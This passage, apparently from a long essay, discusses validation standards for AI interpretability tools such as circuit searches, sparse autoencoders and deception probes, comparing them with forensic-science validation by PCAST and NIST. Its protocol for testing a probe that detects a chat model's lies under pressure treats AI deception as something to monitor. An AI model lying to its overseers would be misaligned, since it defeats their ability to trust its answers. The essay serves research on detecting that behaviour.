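- the corrupted inputs, which are altered sentences that break the pattern, for example by changing the second "Tom" to "Sam";
- the ablation, which is what replaces a component's activation, such as zero, an average over many sentences or the activation from a corrupted sentence;
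- the metric for the resulting damage, such as the fall in the model's probability for "Ann" or the change in its preference for "Ann" over "Tom";
- the size of the circuit, meaning how many of the most important connections to keep.

Smaller details can also change the result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that one search method found substantially different circuits depending on the order in which it visited attention heads within a layer. Another method is deterministic, but its results changed with the names in the input sentences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that rephrasing the inputs often changes the circuit.

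*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) explains why small differences have large effects. A search method estimates each connection's importance from a limited sample of inputs and then applies a cutoff. If a connection is near the cutoff, a slight change in its estimate moves it into or out of the circuit.

Better methods can reduce this instability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports 40 runs of a procedure for image models on each of 100 kinds of image. Even for the least stable kinds, any two runs overlapped by more than 95 percent. But the runs differed only in their random seeds, so they do not show what would happen if a second analyst chose another metric.

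How stable a circuit looks also depends on what the analyst takes from it. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, directions added to a model's activations to change its behavior. When the researchers drew new examples, the circuits' connections overlapped by only 58 percent on one task and 77 percent on another, but the steering vectors were nearly the same. Someone who wants only the vector can tolerate an unstable circuit, but it may not be good enough for someone who has to tell a regulator how the model works.

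### How often defensible choices change the claim

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documents that include a description of the system's general logic. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would file compatible statements if they chose different but defensible settings.

Mahale used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and the task with Ann and Tom. Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from a published implementation. Each complete set of choices is a specification. Mahale registered the plan before the main run, including the level of disagreement that would count as a finding, and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome.

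The plan called for 18,480 specifications. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the rule for setting circuit size. The remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed piece of code turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and where in the model it mostly lies.

The statements differed in 73.2 percent of pairs. The most common one, from 41.1 percent of the specifications, placed the behavior in many components in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5 percent, placed it in a few components in the late layers. A regulator who received both would have contradictory accounts of how the same model does the same task.

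Standardizing a single choice did not solve the problem:

| Choice that all analysts make the same way | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted inputs | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

Mahale's measurements count against the possible objection that the circuits are different descriptions of the same mechanism. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of its connections. Two circuits also got the same examples right hardly more often than expected by chance, given each one's accuracy.

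Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1 percent of pairs still disagreed about where the behavior lies. This is far lower than without these restrictions, but above the 20 percent threshold for instability that Mahale had set in advance.

Among circuits of equal size, the full statements disagreed in 27.5 percent of pairs, compared with 42.3 percent for random sets of connections, so the circuits were not just noise. A large random set touches every part of the model and so always produces the same statement, which is the only reason random sets appear more stable than the real circuits without the adjustment for size.

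The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run a planned replication on a second model. The surviving specifications were also unbalanced, because the size rule rejected almost none of the circuits under one metric and 78 percent under another. As a result, a metric meant to supply a quarter of the results supplied 52 percent. The figure of 73.2 percent therefore describes this grid, and other models could do better or worse.

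### The flip rate and the filing criterion

Mahale calls the share of disagreeing pairs the flip rate:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

The flip rate is 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)], where N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that led to claim c. Suppose ten analyses produce four claims, with four analyses supporting the first claim, three the second, two the third and one the last. The sum is 4×3 + 3×2 + 2×1 + 1×0 = 20, and N(N − 1) is 10×9 = 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 20/90, or about 0.78. The modal share, which is the share of analyses that support the most common claim, is 0.4.

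Under Mahale's filing criterion, a provider may file a claim at a tolerance of α if the modal share is at least 1 − α. At a tolerance of 0.2, at least eight of the ten analyses would have to agree. The GPT-2 evidence had a modal share of 0.41 and failed at all three tolerances Mahale had registered, which required modal shares of at least 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95.

To apply the criterion, a provider lists every choice and every option that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each. It also publishes the code that turns results into claims, which must not be a language model because the model's own variation would mix with the variation under study. The provider then runs the analyses and reports the modal share, the flip rate and how many specifications produced nothing under each option. It must also break down any pooled figure, as Mahale did for circuit size.

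This procedure has the advantage that a regulator can use it without deciding which settings are correct. But its loosest tolerance, 0.2, allows more disagreement than it sounds. If eight of ten analyses agree and the other two each reach a claim of their own, the evidence passes even though 38 percent of pairs of analyses disagree. Providers could also improve their results by leaving out inconvenient settings or listing many variants of a favorable one, so a standards body should publish the list of settings itself.

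A protocol should prescribe one main analysis, so that results are comparable, and also require a set of alternative analyses to show whether the claim depends on the choice of main analysis. A flip rate of zero would be the wrong goal, because any protocol can achieve it by dictating every setting, and the analysts might then all agree on a false claim.

Mahale's results also suggest that a committee could easily standardize the wrong thing. The combination of ablation and corrupted inputs explained 78.8 percent of the variation in circuit size, a measure of structure, while the metric explained 0.7 percent. A committee with only those figures would probably standardize the ablation first. That would cut disagreement between the filed claims by only three percentage points, while standardizing the metric would cut it by almost 14. A committee should start from the statement that people will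 rely on and measure which choices change it.

### A one-page protocol for a deception probe

The protocol sketched below is for testing whether a probe detects lies that a chat model tells under pressure. Its numbers are examples that validation would have to justify.

1. Test this claim and no other: the probe flags at least 80 percent of the model's lies under pressure and at most 2 percent of its honest answers. Do not claim that the model uses what the probe detects.
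2. Record the exact version of the model, its system prompt and its sampling settings.
3. Train the main probe with the honest and deceptive instructions that the standard prescribes. Train nine more with the alternative wordings it lists.
4. Read six layers, at 30, 42, 55, 67, 80 and 90 percent of the model's depth. At each layer, average the activations over the whole answer except its last five tokens.
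5. Fit a linear probe at each layer and average the six scores.
6. Fit the same kind of probe to randomly shuffled labels. Ask a language model to judge the same answers from the text alone. Report both results beside the probe's.
7. Take 1,000 honest answers that are in neither the training data nor the test data. Set the threshold so that the probe flags ten of them, and do not change it afterward.
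8. Obtain 500 lies and 500 honest answers from someone who did not build the probe. Report how many of each the probe flags, with 95 percent confidence intervals.
9. Set thresholds for the nine alternative probes in the same way and test them on the same answers. Report how many of the ten probes support the claim.
10. Test the main probe for confusion between lying and disobedience, unlikely answers or a character's beliefs. Put any failure in the first paragraph of the report.

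Steps 3 and 9 take account of Natarajan and colleagues' finding that the wording of the instructions matters most. Step 9 is a small version of Mahale's test. If only four of the ten probes support the claim, the main result may depend heavily on its wording. Step 6 would show whether reading the activations adds anything to reading the text.

### Why following a protocol is not proof

Lan and colleagues propose guidelines that apply to many interpretability tools. They ask researchers to test an explanation on altered inputs and new data, and to use random or complete sets of examples and report the failures. They also ask researchers to run the method on a random model or scrambled labels, and to intervene in the model rather than rely on correlations. For one common way of finding circuits, they set out a ten-step audit that starts with defining the behavior and ends with repeating the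 analysis with other metrics, corrupted inputs, seeds and prompts. They do not specify how much agreement is enough, but Mahale's criterion is one way to decide.

The proposed guidelines would set minimum requirements and stay open to revision. Researchers would debate each proposal on a public platform, with evidence for and against it. The argument for starting now, despite the objection that the field is too young for standards, is that early drafts would at least expose disagreements and that the record will be harder to organize later. Nobody has shown that the guidelines catch bad studies, and the platform has no users yet.

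Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. A guideline should help researchers notice what they have left out, and an auditor should treat it as one part of a wider judgment. The probe protocol above has the same weakness, because a team could follow all ten steps with a probe that responds to a confounder nobody has thought to test.

An auditor should not simply count the checks that a study passes, because a study can pass nearly all of them and its central claim can still fail. In a hypothetical case from Lan and colleagues, a model reads short descriptions of patients and marks possible heart attacks as urgent, and researchers claim to have found the components responsible. The auditors find that the corrupted inputs and baselines are sound and that the main results reproduce. But the researchers had measured only the probability of the label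 "urgent." When the auditors instead measure the model's preference for "urgent" over "not urgent," they find that several of the supposedly important components contribute nothing to that preference or reduce it.

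## Showing that a method works before standardizing it

A protocol can make analysts agree on a wrong answer, and forensic hair comparison shows how such an error can go unnoticed. In 2002 the FBI used DNA to check some of its own past comparisons of hairs under a microscope. Examiners had found the two hairs indistinguishable in 80 of these comparisons, but in nine of the 80 the hairs came from different people. A stricter protocol for describing hairs would not have exposed the problem, because examiners could have followed it exactly without learning how often two people have hair that looks the same.

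*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) includes the FBI's check in its evidence. The report came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama. Obama had asked in 2015 what more could be done on the scientific side after the Academy's report. The council set out what counts as evidence that a method works and judged seven methods by that standard.

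### Foundational validity and validity as applied

A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Repeatable means that the same examiner gets the same result again, and reproducible means that different examiners get the same result. An accurate method gives correct results both for samples that share a source and for samples that don't. A method has validity as applied in a particular case if the examiner has shown in tests that they can use it, used it properly in that case, and claims no more than the studies support.

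Forensic evidence can fail because an analyst misapplies a valid method or because the method itself is unproven. DNA analysis of one person's blood is foundationally valid, but an analyst can still mix up two tubes. A bite-mark examiner can work carefully, but the conclusion is worth little because nobody has shown that the method identifies the biter.

PCAST held that experience, certification, accreditation and standardized protocols cannot replace measured error rates. Examiners rarely learn the right answer in real cases, so a long career does not show how often they are wrong. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified that the error rate was one in 11 million because the FBI knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications, but this assumed that the FBI knew of every mistake.

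| Method | Finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Valid |
| DNA from a complex mixture | Valid for some software, with three contributors and at least 20 percent of the DNA from the smallest |
| Fingerprints | Valid, but false positives could be as frequent as 1 in 306 by one study and 1 in 18 by another |
| Firearms | Not yet valid, with only one well-designed study |
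| Bite marks | Far from valid |
| Matching a print to one particular shoe | No suitable studies |
| Hair | Not valid on the studies that the Justice Department cited |

### How prosecutors and practitioners replied

NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, read the report as a call for prosecutors not to offer evidence from the methods that fell short and for federal judges not to admit it. The council had said that it was addressing only the science and that admissibility was for the courts to decide. On the day the report was published, the Justice Department said that the council had overlooked "numerous published research studies" and that this omission discredited the report.

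The council then asked for the missing studies. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) reported that 26 parties had replied and cited more than 400 papers, most of which the council had already reviewed. The Justice Department told the council in late December that it had no studies to add.

Many forensic organizations argued that a method could be valid without such tests, but none proposed another way to show validity. OSAC's fingerprint subcommittee compared forensic science to medicine, where doctors often rely on experience when evidence is lacking. PCAST answered that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no legal rule requires their methods to be reliable, whereas the rules of evidence require reliable methods for expert testimony.

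The subcommittee also worried that testing examiners would use up money needed to study how they reach decisions and to replace their judgment with measurement. This was a better argument, and the council accepted it for fingerprint examination, where researchers had already measured error rates. The council told other disciplines they could either measure their error rates or stop testifying until they had an objective method.

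Mark Perlin, who developed a program for interpreting DNA mixtures, said that testing it was unnecessary because its mathematics could not wrongly implicate anyone. The council replied that the mathematics was sound but that its assumptions about DNA profiles could be wrong. Perlin's program and a competitor's had reached different conclusions about the same sample in a murder case. An interpretability method with an elegant derivation also needs testing, because its assumptions could be wrong too.

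### Black-box studies

In a black-box study, researchers give many examiners many pairs of samples whose true source the researchers know, and count the wrong answers without studying how the examiners reached them. Like Morrison and colleagues later, PCAST asked for realistic samples and for the answers to be hidden from the examiners. It also wanted researchers with no stake in the result to fix the design in advance and release their data, and it wanted a separate group to reach a similar result.

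The best-known example is *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), in which 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of fingerprints from a pool of 744. The team chose difficult pairs. For example, it found the pairs from different people by searching an FBI database of 58 million people for the prints most similar to a given print.

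Examiners wrongly declared a match six times in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, or 0.1 percent. They missed a true match in 7.5 percent of comparisons of prints from the same person, and 85 percent of examiners did so at least once. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught each of the six. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports a retest in which examiners repeated none of four false matches but 30 percent of missed matches.

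To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, describe a later study in which 156 examiners each judged 100 pairs of prints. When the prints came from different people, examiners wrongly reported a match in 0.2 percent of their answers, close to the earlier result. But *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* cites other work, done under different conditions, that found error rates of 15.9 and 18.1 percent. It also notes that examiners may be more cautious when they know they are being tested.

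That paper's main objection is that the low error rates do not describe the performance of any defined method. Fingerprint examiners follow a common sequence of steps, but the steps don't specify how many matching features are enough. The studies therefore measured a mixture of personal methods, and a laboratory cannot reproduce the result by following the written steps. A standards body would have to write a protocol detailed enough to test, treat it as a draft, and adopt it only if the results are good.

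Firearms research shows how a poor study design can hide errors. In a closed-set study, an examiner matches bullets to a group of guns that always includes the right one, which allows matching by elimination. According to PCAST, such studies underestimated false positives by more than a factor of 100. OSAC's firearms subcommittee defended such designs on the grounds that examiners sort groups of ammunition in real cases, but in court examiners testify that a bullet came from one particular gun. A test of SAE feature labels would have the same flaw if it offered five descriptions and always included the correct one.

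The one well-designed study available in 2016 estimated the false-positive rate for firearms comparisons at 1 in 66. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) later reported on 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteers. The estimated false-positive rates were 0.66 percent for bullets and 0.93 percent for cartridge cases, with upper limits of about 1.4 and 1.6 percent. These results are useful support, but all three researchers worked at the FBI Laboratory, so they did not meet the condition of having no stake.

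### Inconclusive answers

Examiners may also answer that the evidence is inconclusive, and the error rate depends on how researchers count those answers. In an extreme example from PCAST, a method produces 990 inconclusive answers and ten false positives in 1,000 tests. The false positives are 1 percent of all answers but 100 percent of the conclusive ones. The council argued that juries should hear the second figure, because prosecutors usually present conclusive results.

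The choice matters less when fewer answers are inconclusive. For fingerprints, it changes the false-positive rate from 1 in 681 to 1 in 604. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, raised the same objection to a handwriting study by Hicklin and colleagues. Examiners wrongly attributed samples from different writers to one person in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1 percent. Excluding the 547 inconclusive answers would raise the rate to 3.6 percent, and counting them all as errors would raise it to 17.8 percent.

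That last figure is too harsh, since some samples contain too little information. Ulery and colleagues point out that no absolute criterion exists for deciding when the evidence is sufficient. But leaving out inconclusive answers would reward an examiner who avoids every difficult comparison. Researchers should report both the error rate among conclusive answers and the share of inconclusive ones. They should do the same for interpretability tools that sometimes return nothing, as when some circuit searches in Mahale's study found no circuit of acceptable size.

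### What a false-positive rate means

A false-positive rate is the share of different-source pairs that examiners wrongly call a match. People easily confuse it with the share of declared matches that are wrong. NIJ, the Justice Department's research institute, made this mistake when it said that examiners who declared a match were wrong once in 1,000 times. The FBI's 11 percent figure for hair, however, was the share of declared matches that were wrong.

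To get from one to the other, one must know how common true matches are. If S is the share of true cases that a test detects, F is its false-positive rate and R is the number of negative cases for each true one, then:

share of positive results that are correct = (S/F) / (S/F + R)

Suppose a probe flags 80 percent of a model's lies and 2 percent of its honest answers, and one answer in 100 is a lie. In 10,000 answers, the probe would flag 80 of the 100 lies and 198 of the 9,900 honest answers, so only 29 percent of the flagged answers would be lies. The probe may still be useful for choosing which answers to review, but a single flag would be weak evidence that the model had lied.

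### How many trials are enough

A test with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no errors in ten trials, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent, and with none in 100 it could be as high as 3 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials without an error, or about 475 if one error occurs.

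The sample protocol for a deception probe used 500 honest answers to test a claim of at most 2 percent false alarms. If the probe flagged ten of them, the observed rate would be exactly 2 percent, but the true rate could easily be higher. The probe could flag no more than four for the upper confidence bound on the true rate to fall below 2 percent.

These calculations assume that trials are independent, which was not true in the fingerprint study. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3 percent of the same-source pairs they saw. If every pair were equally difficult, two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair 0.3 percent of the time (5.3 percent of 5.3 percent). Ulery and colleagues estimated the actual figure at 0.85 percent, because some pairs misled many examiners.

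Running many prompts on one model has a similar problem. If a tool works perfectly on four models out of five and fails completely on the fifth, a team that picks one model at random and runs 3,000 prompts has an 80 percent chance of seeing no errors. A team that saw none would calculate an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the error rate, which is reasonable for that model and kind of prompt but badly wrong for the tool across all five models.

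A common correction divides the total number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per model and ρ measures how similar results on the same model are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.1, then 300 prompts on each of ten models count as about 97 independent trials, while 3,000 prompts on one model count as about ten, and adding more prompts on that model would barely raise that number.

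Showing that a tool fails on fewer than 1 percent of models would require testing it on about 300 independent models. Models with planted behaviors could help reach that number, but those built from the same base model are not independent. Most teams should therefore limit their claim to one version of one model.

### Tests on random networks

Interpretability researchers can run a tool on a network that has learned nothing, a control that forensic scientists lack. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. It ran many tests without correcting for their number, so some gave positive results by chance.

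In a similar demonstration, the paper used BERT, an early language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and tested whether the activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Several correlations appeared statistically significant, though they probably wouldn't after correcting for the number of tests. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

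The probe's success is harder to dismiss. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe could detect words like "wonderful" or "terrible." The activations would then contain information about sentiment, as in a trained model, but the network would not have learned to represent it. The paper cites similar results for SAEs, circuits and several other methods.

Its remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones of the same design. With 20 random networks, the probability that the trained network outscores them all by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. For probes, this test removed some false findings and made many effects look much smaller. To learn where a property comes from, researchers can also randomize a single part of the network or use a copy from partway through training. Several of these controls require almost no resources.

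*Dead Salmons* itself calls this a low bar. A circuit can beat every random network and still be one of many incompatible circuits that explain the behavior equally well. New interventions might show which one is right if the circuits predict different results, but more data of the same kind will not. The paper also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. A standard could do the same, as long as nobody presents an exploratory result as a safety finding.

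The evidence on SAEs is similar. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment in which Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In several settings, the average interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues instead randomized parts of the SAE, which tests whether training the SAE adds anything.

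Researchers can also generate artificial data from known features and count how many an SAE recovers. In one test with 128 features, a common type of SAE recovered 98.4 percent of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but 23.4 percent when it could use 50. The result is weak evidence about language models, whose true features nobody knows, but it shows that one setting can determine whether an SAE succeeds.

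### Simple baselines

A tool can find something real and still do no better than a simpler method. One benchmark in the survey tests ways of making a model answer in a chosen language. Adding a direction calculated directly from the model's activations scored 84.5, while the equivalent method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

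A weak baseline can also make a method look better than it is. In one study, classifiers that used SAE features beat a baseline that read only the last token's activation. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the baseline use the other tokens too, much of the advantage of SAE classifiers seemed to disappear, although Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two studies differed in other ways. A standard should therefore require a baseline with access to the same information as the tool.

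### Causal interventions

Random networks and baselines cannot show that a model uses what a tool finds, so researchers also need to intervene on the activations. With an SAE, an intervention can have an accidental side effect. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction also deletes whatever the SAE missed. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the original activation h in place and adding only the effect of the edit:

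h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z and z′ are the feature values before and after the edit, and D converts features back into activations.

An intervention can successfully change a model's answer and still mislead researchers about how the model usually works. Makelov and colleagues described one that did so through a route the model did not normally use. It combined a component that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output with a normally dormant one that could affect the output.

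### Matching the evidence to the claim

In May 2026, Lee, Liu and colleagues assessed four families of interpretability methods in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They asked whether a test could prove a method's claims wrong, whether the method produces the same findings under slightly different conditions, and whether it predicts behavior in new situations. None of the four families met all three standards.

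| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which reach answers through concepts that experts choose | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show the words a model weighs most | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, and the paper gives little justification for some of them. For example, it rates probes "yes" for reproducibility, even though the performance of Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes depended heavily on the wording of the training instructions. A single rating for a whole family of methods also hides differences between uses.

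The October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues avoids this problem by grading the evidence for each kind of claim about an SAE feature:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the feature is right | Selected examples that activate it | Correct predictions on new examples, including near misses, and a poor fit to similar features |
| The feature predicts a property | A correlation in the training data | Success on new data against a baseline with the same information, and checks for confounding |
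| The feature is part of a mechanism | A change in behavior without proper controls | Controls for reconstruction error and tests of other routes |
| The feature can control behavior | A few selected successes | Better results than other methods, with side effects measured |

A standards body could use such a list to approve a tool for one claim at a time. For example, it might approve a deception probe for flagging lies by one version of a model after the probe has been tested on enough independent examples. The developer could not cite that approval as evidence that the model contains a mechanism for lying, because that claim would need the intervention tests in the third row.

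## Testing the software and supplying reference samples

Testing fingerprint comparison mostly means testing the examiner, but other forensic methods consist largely of software. A program copies the contents of a phone, or calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect, and the examiner chooses the settings and explains the result. These methods, which laboratories have tested for more than 20 years, are the closest forensic precedent for probes, SAEs and circuit searches.

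### How NIST tests a forensic tool

NIST's Computer Forensics Tool Testing program has tested products since 2002. A committee of law enforcement representatives chooses the products and the function to test, such as copying a hard drive or searching it for text. Vendors can ask for a test, but under NIST's *Methodology Overview* (2017) the committee decides.

No published standards existed for such tools, so NIST had to write its own specifications. According to NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022), staff examine the products on the market, separate the core features that all of them offer from the optional ones, and list what each feature should do. They then post the draft for public comment. Because the specification is based on what existing tools do, a tool won't fail for being unable to recover a type of file that no product can recover.

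The next step is to break each requirement into test assertions, which are statements that a tester can check. NIST's *Mobile Device Forensic Tool Specification, Test Assertions and Test Cases* (2025) requires a tool to present all the data it supports from a copy of a phone's memory. One assertion under this requirement is that the tool shows every call with its type, time and duration. In some test cases, the tester causes a problem on purpose, such as disconnecting the phone while the tool is copying it, or altering the finished copy and then opening it. The tool passes only if it warns the user.

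NIST also needs reference data with known contents. For text searches, it built files in which the word "DireWolf" appears 15 times, each time followed by a unique number, so that a tester can see which occurrences a tool missed. The files also contain "WOLF," "wolf" and "WereWolf" to catch tools that match too much. For disk copying, NIST labels each sector with its address, written in the sector itself, so that a tester can spot any sector that ends up in the wrong place.

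Testing produces a public report on one version of one product. NIST's *General Test Methodology for Computer Forensic Tools* (2001) calls for the report to identify the exact version, the test environment and the criteria. The committee and the vendor review the report before the Department of Homeland Security publishes it. Versions change quickly. NIST's *Mobile Devices* lists a May 2025 report on version 2.5 of Belkasoft Evidence Center X and a report on version 2.7 published ten weeks later. The tests also have to change as phones do. In 2008 they covered contacts, calls and messages, and NIST has since added social media, fitness data and payment apps.

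### What the tests found

NIST has tested more than 250 tools, and most worked with only minor anomalies. The worst failure it has seen was in SafeBack 2.0, a disk-copying program, in 2003. In one configuration, the program copied only about 2.1 million of a disk's 17.9 million sectors but reported success. The vendor fixed the fault within two days of hearing about it.

SafeBack's fault would have occurred every time someone used that configuration, and only then. NIST argues that software errors are usually systematic in this way, so a list of the conditions under which a tool fails is more useful than an error rate. This is persuasive for disk copying, where a user can check whether a condition applies, but less so for a deception probe, because the user often can't tell whether an answer is of the kind the probe misclassifies. A report on a probe should therefore give both the conditions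 under which it is known to fail and the error rates discussed in the previous section.

A pass or fail result can also leave out how close a tool came. When NIST tests programs that recover deleted pictures, it checks whether the picture opens and, separately, how much of the original data came back. One program returned a file that would not open, although only the last block was missing. Similarly, a circuit search that misses only one of a circuit's components should get a different report from one that finds none.

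NIST cannot test every combination of tool, computer and device. It acknowledges that laboratories still duplicate one another's tests, each using its own data and requirements. Vendors also sometimes fix a problem without telling users.

### Software that interprets mixed DNA

Anyone can check afterward whether a disk was copied correctly. Interpreting mixed DNA is more like interpretability, because the software infers something that nobody can observe directly.

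From a mixed sample, the laboratory's instrument produces a series of peaks whose heights depend partly on how much DNA each person left. Probabilistic genotyping software proposes combinations of DNA profiles that could have produced the peaks and calculates how well each combination explains them. It then reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(peaks | the suspect contributed) / P(peaks | an unknown person contributed instead)

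A ratio of 20,000 means that the peaks are 20,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if the suspect did not. The odds that the suspect contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they may not be 20,000 to 1.

Developers validate such a program first, using mixtures from known people. They check that the ratio is usually high for real contributors and low for everyone else, and that it approaches 1, the neutral value, as the sample gets poorer. Each laboratory then validates the program again with mixtures it has made and run on its own instruments. ANSI/ASB Standard 018, which the Academy Standards Board published in 2020, sets the requirements for validation. It also covers how a laboratory turns the results into a protocol for casework and verifies that protocol. The board began revising the standard in September 2025, according to OSAC.

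Local validation is necessary because the same program can give different users very different answers. *STRmix (TM) collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation* (2019) gave two mixtures to 174 participants who all used STRmix. For the mixture with little DNA, five participants excluded the person of interest or called the comparison inconclusive, and the others reported ratios from 20,000 to 8 million. For the other mixture, which had about ten times the signal, the highest ratio was only ten times the lowest.

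The largest cause of disagreement was that participants assumed different numbers of contributors. The second was their decisions to leave out parts of the profile, and the third was local differences in reading the peaks. The program's own randomness had the smallest effect. Participants' choices in using the software mattered more than the software itself, as they did in Mahale's study of circuits.

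Some settings do transfer well between laboratories. ISHI News' *Evaluation of Inter-laboratory Probabilistic Genotyping Parameters* describes an experiment in which eight laboratories each supplied 20 mixtures. The true contributors ranked consistently against a database of 10,081 profiles across the eight laboratories' versions of STRmix. But consistent rankings are easier to achieve than consistent likelihood ratios, because the ratios can change a lot without changing who ranks first.

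Public evidence has accumulated more slowly. In a 2021 draft review, NIST concluded that too little data was publicly available for outsiders to assess how reliable these methods were. Laboratories had done many validation studies, but outsiders could not rely on studies kept in the laboratories' files. NIST included several newer studies in the final version, published in December 2024.

### MIX13

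NIST had already shown how much laboratories could differ when it sent the same DNA data to 108 of them in a 2013 study called MIX13. *NIST Interlaboratory Studies Involving DNA Mixtures (MIX05 and MIX13)* (Butler, Kline and Coble, 2018) describes the study's five invented cases, which had two, three or four contributors, some of them potentially related.

The hardest case was a ski mask from a robbery, with DNA from four people. Laboratories received the profiles of two of them and of a fifth person who had no connection to the case. Hawkins reports in *MIX13 Reveals Potential Errors in DNA Testing* that only seven laboratories solved the case completely and more than 70 percent implicated the fifth person. Other counts of the wrong answers are slightly lower, but in all of them most laboratories implicated that person.

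This is not an error rate for real cases, because some laboratories skipped the second analyst's review they would normally carry out, according to NIST's *MIX13 Interlaboratory Study on DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2018). The study was also meant to expose the weaknesses of an older statistic that many laboratories then used, which it did. Researchers later ran the same cases through four probabilistic genotyping programs, and all four programs could interpret the first four cases without difficulty. A published set of reference samples lets people compare new tools with old ones on the same problems.

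### Disputes over source code

Tests can miss a fault that appears only in unusual cases, so some defendants have asked to read the software's code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered New York City's medical examiner to show the defense the code of its Forensic Statistical Tool. The defense's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program dropped data from some calculations without alerting the user. The news organization ProPublica persuaded the judge to make the code public in 2017.

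Perlin's program, TrueAllele, led to a similar dispute. Perlin's company treated the code as a trade secret and argued that validation studies were enough. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a murder defendant's experts could examine the code under a protective order.

Both sides made a valid point. The New York tool had passed its laboratory's validation, so testing alone had not revealed the dropped data. But TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and nobody could establish its accuracy by reading the code.

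Unlike makers of forensic software, interpretability researchers tend to publish the code of their tools, but companies keep the weights of their leading models private. Outsiders can therefore inspect the tools but cannot use them on those models. A standard would need to give independent testers access to both the tools and the models.

### Models with a known circuit

The interpretability equivalent of NIST's disk with numbered sectors is a model built to have known inner workings. Tracr, which Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers therefore know the circuit for certain, but most of the weights are zero, unlike those of a trained model, so the circuit is unrealistically easy to find.

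*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of small transformers trained to contain known circuits. The designers first draw a diagram of the steps the model should follow and assign each step to a component. During training, they run the model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and penalize the model if its output does not change as the diagram implies. They also swap the activations of components outside the circuit and penalize any change in the output. The trained weights resemble those of an ordinary model, and the designers know which component performs each step.

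With models like these, a standards body could write a specification for circuit searches in NIST's style:

| Step | Phone tool | Circuit search |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Present all supported data | Find the components that produce a behavior |
| Assertion | Every call appears with its type, time and duration | Every planted component appears in the result, and no others do |
| Ordinary test | Open a copy with known calls | Search a model with a known circuit |
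| Test of warnings | Alter the copy and open it | Search a model without the behavior and see whether the tool reports that it found nothing |

The last row is especially important because SafeBack's worst fault was falsely reporting success, and many interpretability tools always return an answer. Unlike NIST, the body should also require some things that no current tool does well, because a specification based only on existing tools would give developers no reason to improve them.

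### What shared benchmarks show

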